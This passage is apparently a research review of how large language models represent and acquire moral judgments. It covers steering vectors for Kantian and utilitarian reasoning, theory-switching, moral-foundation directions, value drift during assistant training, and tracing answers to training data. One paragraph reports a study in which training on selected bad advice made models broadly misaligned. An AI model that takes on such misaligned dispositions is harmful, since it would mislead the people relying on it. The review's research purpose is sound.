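At double strength, the tone vectors passed the 1/12 threshold in all three models, and each moved responses toward its intended tone. The theory vectors passed it only in OLMo, but both lowered the utilitarian score there, the Kantian one by more, and the quality of the writing fell too far.

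So steering can separate some rivals in these models. But the comparison doesn't prove that the smaller overlap is the reason. Tone may be easier to steer because a few words can convey pessimism, whereas applying a theory takes an argument.

If the shared part is the problem, one remedy is to remove it and push only along the specific direction. At ordinary strength, this produced about 10% of the separation that written instructions did, which was no more than a random vector produced. Stronger pushes produced 25% to 40% of that separation. Even stronger pushes made the responses less coherent or less accurate about the facts of the case.

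Xu and Sun then tried replacing the hidden state at the end of the neutral prompt, in every layer, with the one from the Kantian or utilitarian prompt. The model then gave the same probabilities for its first word as with the full instruction, but the rest of the response hardly differed between the two theories. This is probably because the model keeps using the words of the instruction as it generates the response, and the neutral prompt doesn't contain them.

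### Switching theories partway through

Steering toward one theory also assumes that a model normally reasons from one theory at a time. Huang, Kwak and An (2026) found in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* that models often mix theories. GPT-5, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B reasoned about 1,200 scenarios in four written steps. For each step, another model divided 100 points among five ethical theories, and the researchers called the highest-scoring theory dominant.

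The dominant theory changed between consecutive steps 55% to 58% of the time, depending on the model. Only 16% to 18% of responses kept the same theory throughout. All three models tended to become more utilitarian at the third step, perhaps because the prompt asked them to consider "multiple perspectives" there.

These figures probably make the reasoning sound more erratic than it was, because the dominant theory typically received only 35 of the 100 points. If deontology led utilitarianism by 35 to 33 in one step and trailed it by 33 to 35 in the next, this would count as a complete switch, though the reasoning had hardly changed.

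Switching between theories is not necessarily a fault. In a separate experiment with six OpenAI models, step-by-step answers matched the benchmark labels 60.8% of the time when models could draw on any theory and 53.4% when they were limited to one. But judgments were easier to overturn when the reasoning had switched theories. After a persuasive message, Llama and Qwen reported changing their judgment in 88% of those trials, compared with 68% of trials without switching. This comparison used only 40 responses, each tested with three messages.

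Huang and colleagues then built steering vectors from the difference between responses that kept to one ethical theory and responses that switched theories, and used the vectors in two different ways.

In one experiment, Huang and colleagues added a vector to saved hidden states and used a probe to read which theory was dominant. The rate of switching between theories fell by at most 6.7% for Llama and 8.9% for Qwen. The models generated no new text, so this shows only that the vector changed the probe's reading. Huang and colleagues treat the figures as upper limits on what steering might achieve.

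In the other, they added the vector while the models were writing and measured accuracy. Before steering, Qwen was 2.8 percentage points more accurate on the scenarios where it had kept one theory than on those where it had switched. Steering widened this gap to 4.0 points. In Llama, the gap went from 1.3 points to −0.2.

Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that steering changes the relationship between consistency and accuracy, though in no consistent direction. The data hardly support even that claim, because with about 200 scenarios in one group and 300 in the other, each gap has a margin of error of around 9 points. The steered models also ran in a compressed 4-bit form, while the unsteered ones did not. Qwen's accuracy rose by more than 6 points in both groups, which is much larger than the change in the gap, and the compression may have caused that rise.

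They had built vectors for four theories but used only the utilitarian one in these runs. Repeating the runs with the Kantian vector, and with an unsteered 4-bit model, would show whether the theory made any difference.

### What a successful push can establish

A random vector is a weak control because it rules out only that any disturbance would have had the same effect. To show that a vector works through the concept it is named after, a researcher has to compare it with the most similar vector that should not have that effect. Liga and colleagues applied the same logic when they compared moral judgments with judgments about manners, and there too the apparent specialisation mostly disappeared.

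A utilitarian vector is a good control for the claim that a vector produces Kantian reasoning in particular. For the broader claim that it produces ethical reasoning, a vector for a legal or economic perspective would be better.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, describe a similar limit. If editing a layer makes a model refuse requests, this shows that the edit changes refusals under the tested conditions, but doesn't prove that the researchers have found the mechanism of refusal. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, add that many different vectors can have practically the same effect. They found this for traits such as politeness and formality, even when two vectors calculated by different methods pointed in quite different directions. A vector's effect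 therefore can't identify a single direction as the model's own representation of a trait.

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) proposes a stricter standard: checking whether the model's later computation uses the edited value as the concept requires. For example, if a vector made a model Kantian, raising the number of lives that a lie would save from five to 500 should affect its verdict less than before. A model that had only picked up Kantian vocabulary would respond to the change as much as before.

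The general lesson about controls follows from logic, so it doesn't depend on the number of models. The finding that Kantian and utilitarian vectors are interchangeable rests on only three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, 32 dilemmas in English and mostly one layer. One later test, at layer 26 of Llama, did reach the threshold, but only just (0.09).

The scoring is another weakness, because Xu and Sun had no human ratings. A second scorer, Claude Opus 4.6, checked only two of the six settings for each model. Its scores also showed that neither setting separated the theories, but its Kantian scores correlated with the first scorer's at only 0.22 to 0.34. OLMo's unsteered answer about the cheating student scored 0.83 for both theories, which seems high for an appeal to best practices.

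Studies of larger models offer some support. *How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* examined 13 open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters and found that the directions for six moral systems were distinct but could substitute for one another. It describes what the directions share as endorsement, whereas Xu and Sun describe it as a request to apply a theory. *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models* (Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan, 2026) found overlapping representations of five theories in six models of up to 72 billion parameters, though its probes partly responded to the wording of the test questions.

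The models must still distinguish the theories somewhere in their computation, because written instructions separated the two almost perfectly. Xu and Sun also scored the reasons in each response, not the verdict. In the cheating case, both theories forbid falsifying the evidence, so even a perfect Kantian vector would have left the decision unchanged. Dilemmas such as the footbridge, where the theories disagree, would show whether the vectors also have interchangeable effects on verdicts.

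## Tracing moral answers back to training

The methods so far explain a judgment by what happens when a trained model answers. A judgment can also be explained developmentally, by how someone came to judge that way. If a three-year-old says that hitting is wrong even when a teacher allows it, a developmental psychologist wants to know when the child began to think so, and whether the belief came from a scolding, from seeing another child cry, or from something else.

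A model's reasons and its training can both explain the same moral answer. A woman may refuse to lie because she has made a promise, and care about promises because of how her parents raised her. In the same way, a model's stated reason can be faithful without mentioning its training.

If a model's developer publishes enough about it, researchers can compare versions saved during training (checkpoints), search the training text, and train a second model with some of the text left out. Psychologists can compare children of different ages, but they can't read everything a child has heard or raise the same child twice.

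### A direction for each moral foundation

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) compared seven base models with their instruction-tuned versions. The models came from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and had 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each of Haidt's five foundations, the researchers collected over 200 one-sentence stories, most written by GPT-5 mini. In one Care story, a girl laughs at a student who forgets her lines in a school play. Another set described people breaking social conventions.

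They recorded the hidden state at the last token of each story and calculated:

Care direction = average hidden state for Care stories − average for social-norm stories

They did this for every foundation in every layer, then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. They scored each post by how far its hidden state lay along the direction. If the Care direction captures something general about care, posts labelled Care should score higher than the comparison posts.

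Labelled posts outscored comparison posts more often than chance in all seven base models and for all five foundations, but not by much. In the best base model, a labelled post scored higher about 66% of the time on average, where chance would be 50%. For Loyalty, the typical figure was 56%. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers reported the layer with the largest separation.

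The effect of assistant training on the separation varied by model family. The separation rose by 0.35 standard deviations for Care in Llama 3.1 8B and by 0.25 for Sanctity in Mistral 7B, but fell for all five foundations in Qwen2.5 7B. The increases are better evidence than the decreases because the researchers measured the change at the layer that had been best for the base model, which tends to make the assistant-trained version look worse.

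Yu and colleagues conclude that the moral structure arises in pretraining and that later training selectively rewires it. The first claim is plausible because the base models already had some of the structure. But later training may add more than "rewires" suggests. The increase for Care in Llama 8B is nearly as large as the typical base model's separation for Authority (0.39), the foundation base models separated best.

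The researchers also looked for features that pointed in nearly the same direction as each foundation. GPT-5.1 described the texts that activated them, and people checked the descriptions. Some of the Care features in the instruction-tuned Llama 8B are convincing matches, such as one that responds to graphic accounts of suffering. Other matches are doubtful. One Authority feature responds to job titles such as "assistant professor", and one Fairness feature responds to the quality of evidence in medical studies. No feature was confidently matched to Loyalty.

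Finally, they steered the models along each direction during a questionnaire about moral foundations. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the foundation's rating rose roughly in proportion to the strength of the steering. Steering along the ten best-matching features usually had an even larger effect. But a small amount of steering in almost any direction will change a rating roughly in proportion to its strength, and the researchers chose the layer where the rating rose most steeply. They don't seem to have tried random directions, which would help in judging the 68 out of 70 result.

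### Moral content or badness in general

Liga and colleagues found that the attention heads most important for moral judgments were about as important for judgments about manners. The directions for the foundations could likewise reflect how bad something is, whether or not it is a moral matter.

Yu and colleagues took two precautions against this. The social-norm stories also describe people misbehaving, so subtracting them should remove whatever all misbehaviour has in common. But mocking someone is usually worse than breaking a convention, and the researchers didn't match the two sets for severity. They also used a program that scores the emotional tone of words, and found that the moral stories were not consistently more negative than the others. That rules out a simple difference in vocabulary, but the moral stories could still describe worse behaviour, because a story can describe cruelty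 in neutral words. In one of them, for example, a man cancels a blind date as soon as he sees the woman.

A single scale of badness couldn't produce different directions for different foundations, so the models must also be distinguishing something else, possibly the subject of the story. Stories about authority tend to involve bosses and teachers, so a direction that picks out workplaces and schools would separate authority stories from stories about care. The five foundations were also not all distinct, since the directions for Loyalty and Authority nearly coincided in all 14 models.

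The best evidence against the general-badness explanation comes from another steering test, which used the difference between Care and Authority stories. Both sets describe moral violations, so much of their badness should cancel out. Pushing the models towards Care changed their answers to a separate values questionnaire in the predicted direction in 64 of 84 cases, for example by raising concern for others and lowering conformity. However, the 84 cases overlap because some scores are averages of others. The same push moved stated political views in the predicted direction in only four of the 14 models.

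### Watching moral concepts form

Comparing a base model with its assistant version gives only two points in its development. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, used 37 checkpoints from the first 36,000 steps of training OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, and tested at each whether probes could distinguish sentences about six moral foundations (Haidt's five and liberty) from matched neutral sentences.

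The probes were right 51% of the time before training, 73% after 1,000 steps and 97% after 5,000. The test sets had only eight pairs of sentences per foundation, but the trend is clear. The directions the probes used also overlapped more, as their average cosine rose from 0.06 to 0.34 and then fell to 0.29.

Reblitz-Richardson takes this overlap as a sign of a shared moral component, because directions for six non-moral concepts, such as tense and grammaticality, hardly overlapped in the trained model (0.013). But those six concepts are largely unrelated, so their directions had no obvious reason to overlap. Six kinds of emotional but non-moral sentence would be a fairer comparison, and Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that this test has not been done.

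The network may at first learn little more than a sensitivity to individual words. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) used the same 37 checkpoints and found that probes could detect single morally loaded words after about 1,000 training steps, but moral meaning that depends on how words combine only after about 5,000. Both studies tested whether the network distinguishes moral sentences from others, not how it judges a dilemma such as whether to push a man off a footbridge.

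### Moral answers from base models

A base model may contain information that it doesn't use when someone just asks it a question. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, tried to extract moral judgments from four base models without human labels. They used an existing method, Internal Coherence Maximization, which looks for the set of labels that fits together best according to the model.

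Suppose the researcher has 2,000 claims, such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice", each of which is true or false. The method labels a few of them at random. It then repeatedly picks a claim, asks which label the model finds most probable given the other labelled claims, and corrects any contradictions. It keeps a change if this score improves:

score = total log-probability of each label given all the others − penalty for contradictions

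It also keeps some changes that lower the score, so that the search doesn't get stuck.

On a sample from Norm Bank, a collection of everyday moral judgments, the resulting labels matched people's at least 81% of the time for all four models. When simply asked, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B did little better than chance, and the chat version did about 8 percentage points better than the base version. On everyday cases from the ETHICS benchmark, the method raised the accuracy of base Llama 8B from 65% to 86% and of base Mistral 7B from 67% to 96%. It helped less with utilitarian comparisons, where Llama 8B went from 52% to 60%.

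Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that pretrained models have latent moral reasoning abilities. The word "reasoning" overstates the evidence, because the task was to label short claims. The models could also have been trained on some of the test items, because ETHICS has been public since 2020. But the results suggest that models can learn ordinary moral opinions without assistant training. In these tasks, that training may mostly teach the model to give those opinions when asked.

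The researchers also tested whether models affirm the same human rights for different groups. Base models failed in 12% of cases, chat models in 10%, and the method's labels in 4%. Some of these failures may come from the wording of the test rather than prejudice. It includes statements that people from particular countries, including North Korea, *have* the right to leave their country, which a model could read as a claim about the law and reject as false. Errors were rarer when the statements said that people *should* have the right.

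### What later training changes

The clearest evidence that later training shapes a model's opinions comes from Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*. They trained the same base models on two different sets of sample conversations. At checkpoints during training, they asked the models 550 questions on subjects such as immigration and abortion, and GPT-4o classified the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed.

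Training Llama 3 3B on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 38 percentage points. Most of the change came in the first tenth of training. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of artificial instructions and answers, raised the probability of a neutral answer by only 1 point and that of a supportive answer by 15. Bhatia and colleagues think the difference arose because the WildChat replies came from GPT-3.5, which often gave neutral answers.

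Suppose the WildChat version output the explanation that it stays neutral on immigration out of respect for both sides. This experiment would give reason to doubt this explanation, because the same base model hardly became more neutral when it was trained on Alpaca instead. The explanation could still be true, since training on WildChat could have taught the model to respect both sides as well as to sound neutral.

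The next stage of training, which rewards preferred answers over rejected ones, usually had less effect. The preferred and rejected answers in the standard dataset mostly expressed similar values, so the contrast between them provided little training signal. However, one method still raised support on climate change by 27 points.

Cheung and colleagues found that a chatbot version of Llama had strong biases towards inaction and "no", while its base model did not, which also suggests that later training was responsible. But a difference may appear at a later stage than the one that caused it. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) pretrained models with and without added text about how an assistant with particular values would behave. At the end of pretraining, the two groups scored almost the same on a test of those values (52.1% and 49.3%). Most of the difference emerged only after further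 training to act as an assistant. A researcher who compared only the versions before and after that last stage would have missed the contribution of the earlier text.

Pretraining can also influence the later stage through the reward model, which scores answers during training. Developers usually build the reward model from a language model too, and *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that some reward models kept leanings from their base model even after training on more than 630,000 human preferences.

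### Searching the training text

Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, looked directly for the sources of 26,382 English answers to moral questions. The answers came from OLMo 2 32B, whose training text is public. The researchers used OLMoTrace, which finds phrases in a model's answer that also occur word for word in that text.

About 3% of the text in the answers matched. Of the matching text, 86% was in the model's written reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in the decision. Right and wrong answers matched equally often. Farid and colleagues conclude that the model abstracts from varied sources rather than simply reproducing memorised judgments.

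That may be true, but these figures are weak evidence for it. The researchers capped the density of matches at 5%, so this measure apparently couldn't have detected extensive copying. The decision is also only a short label, which leaves little room for a matching phrase. And a model could repeat a memorised opinion in different words.

More than 96% of the matching documents came from pretraining, but that stage also supplied nearly all the text, so the figure doesn't show that pretraining mattered more to the verdicts. The matches included blogs, debate forums and counselling sites. Farid and colleagues say that a match doesn't show that a document caused a judgment.

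Suppose a model answers that throwing the switch is permissible because "one death is better than five", and a search of its training data finds a blog post with those words. The post may still not explain the verdict. The model may have learned its verdict from other texts that share no phrases with the answer. It may have learned only the phrase from the post, and used it to defend a verdict it would have given anyway. Or it may have learned the same thing from thousands of other pages, so that this one made no difference.

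### Training again without the text

Retraining tests the causal claim. A researcher trains one model on all the text and another on the same text without the suspected source, then compares their answers:

effect of the text = P(permissible, trained with it) − P(permissible, trained without it)

Training is partly random, so the researcher has to train each version several times. The researcher also has to choose how much text to remove. If a thousand pages defend throwing the switch, removing any one of them may not change the model's verdict, even if removing all of them would.

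The main obstacle is the amount of computing that retraining takes. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of grammar, needed about 5,700 hours of GPU time to check its results by retraining. Researchers therefore often use influence functions, which estimate how a model's answer would change if it were retrained without a given example. *Under the Influence* (2026) checked these estimates by training models with and without particular data, and found that the examples picked out were relevant on average but didn't always have the property in question. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the estimates corresponded only weakly to the effect of actually changing the data.

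The method has had some success with harmful behaviour. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) used influence scores to choose examples of bad advice, and training on the high-scoring examples made models more broadly misaligned than training on the low-scoring ones. The study couldn't establish why. The scores were somewhat related to how wrong and how assertive the advice was, but choosing examples by those qualities worked less well than choosing them by score.

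*Assert, don't describe* (2026) examined which kinds of wording in training documents shift a model's reasoning about animal welfare. Text that made moral claims had more effect than concrete descriptions of the same scenes. This suggests that a model may learn a moral view more readily from statements of that view than from the facts people would give to support it.

Retraining could also test where a model's stated reasons come from. A researcher could remove every discussion of the trolley problem from the training text of a small open model, retrain it, and ask whether it is permissible to throw the switch. If the retrained model still said yes but no longer compared five deaths with one, the original model would have learned that reason from the removed discussions but would not have needed them to reach its verdict.
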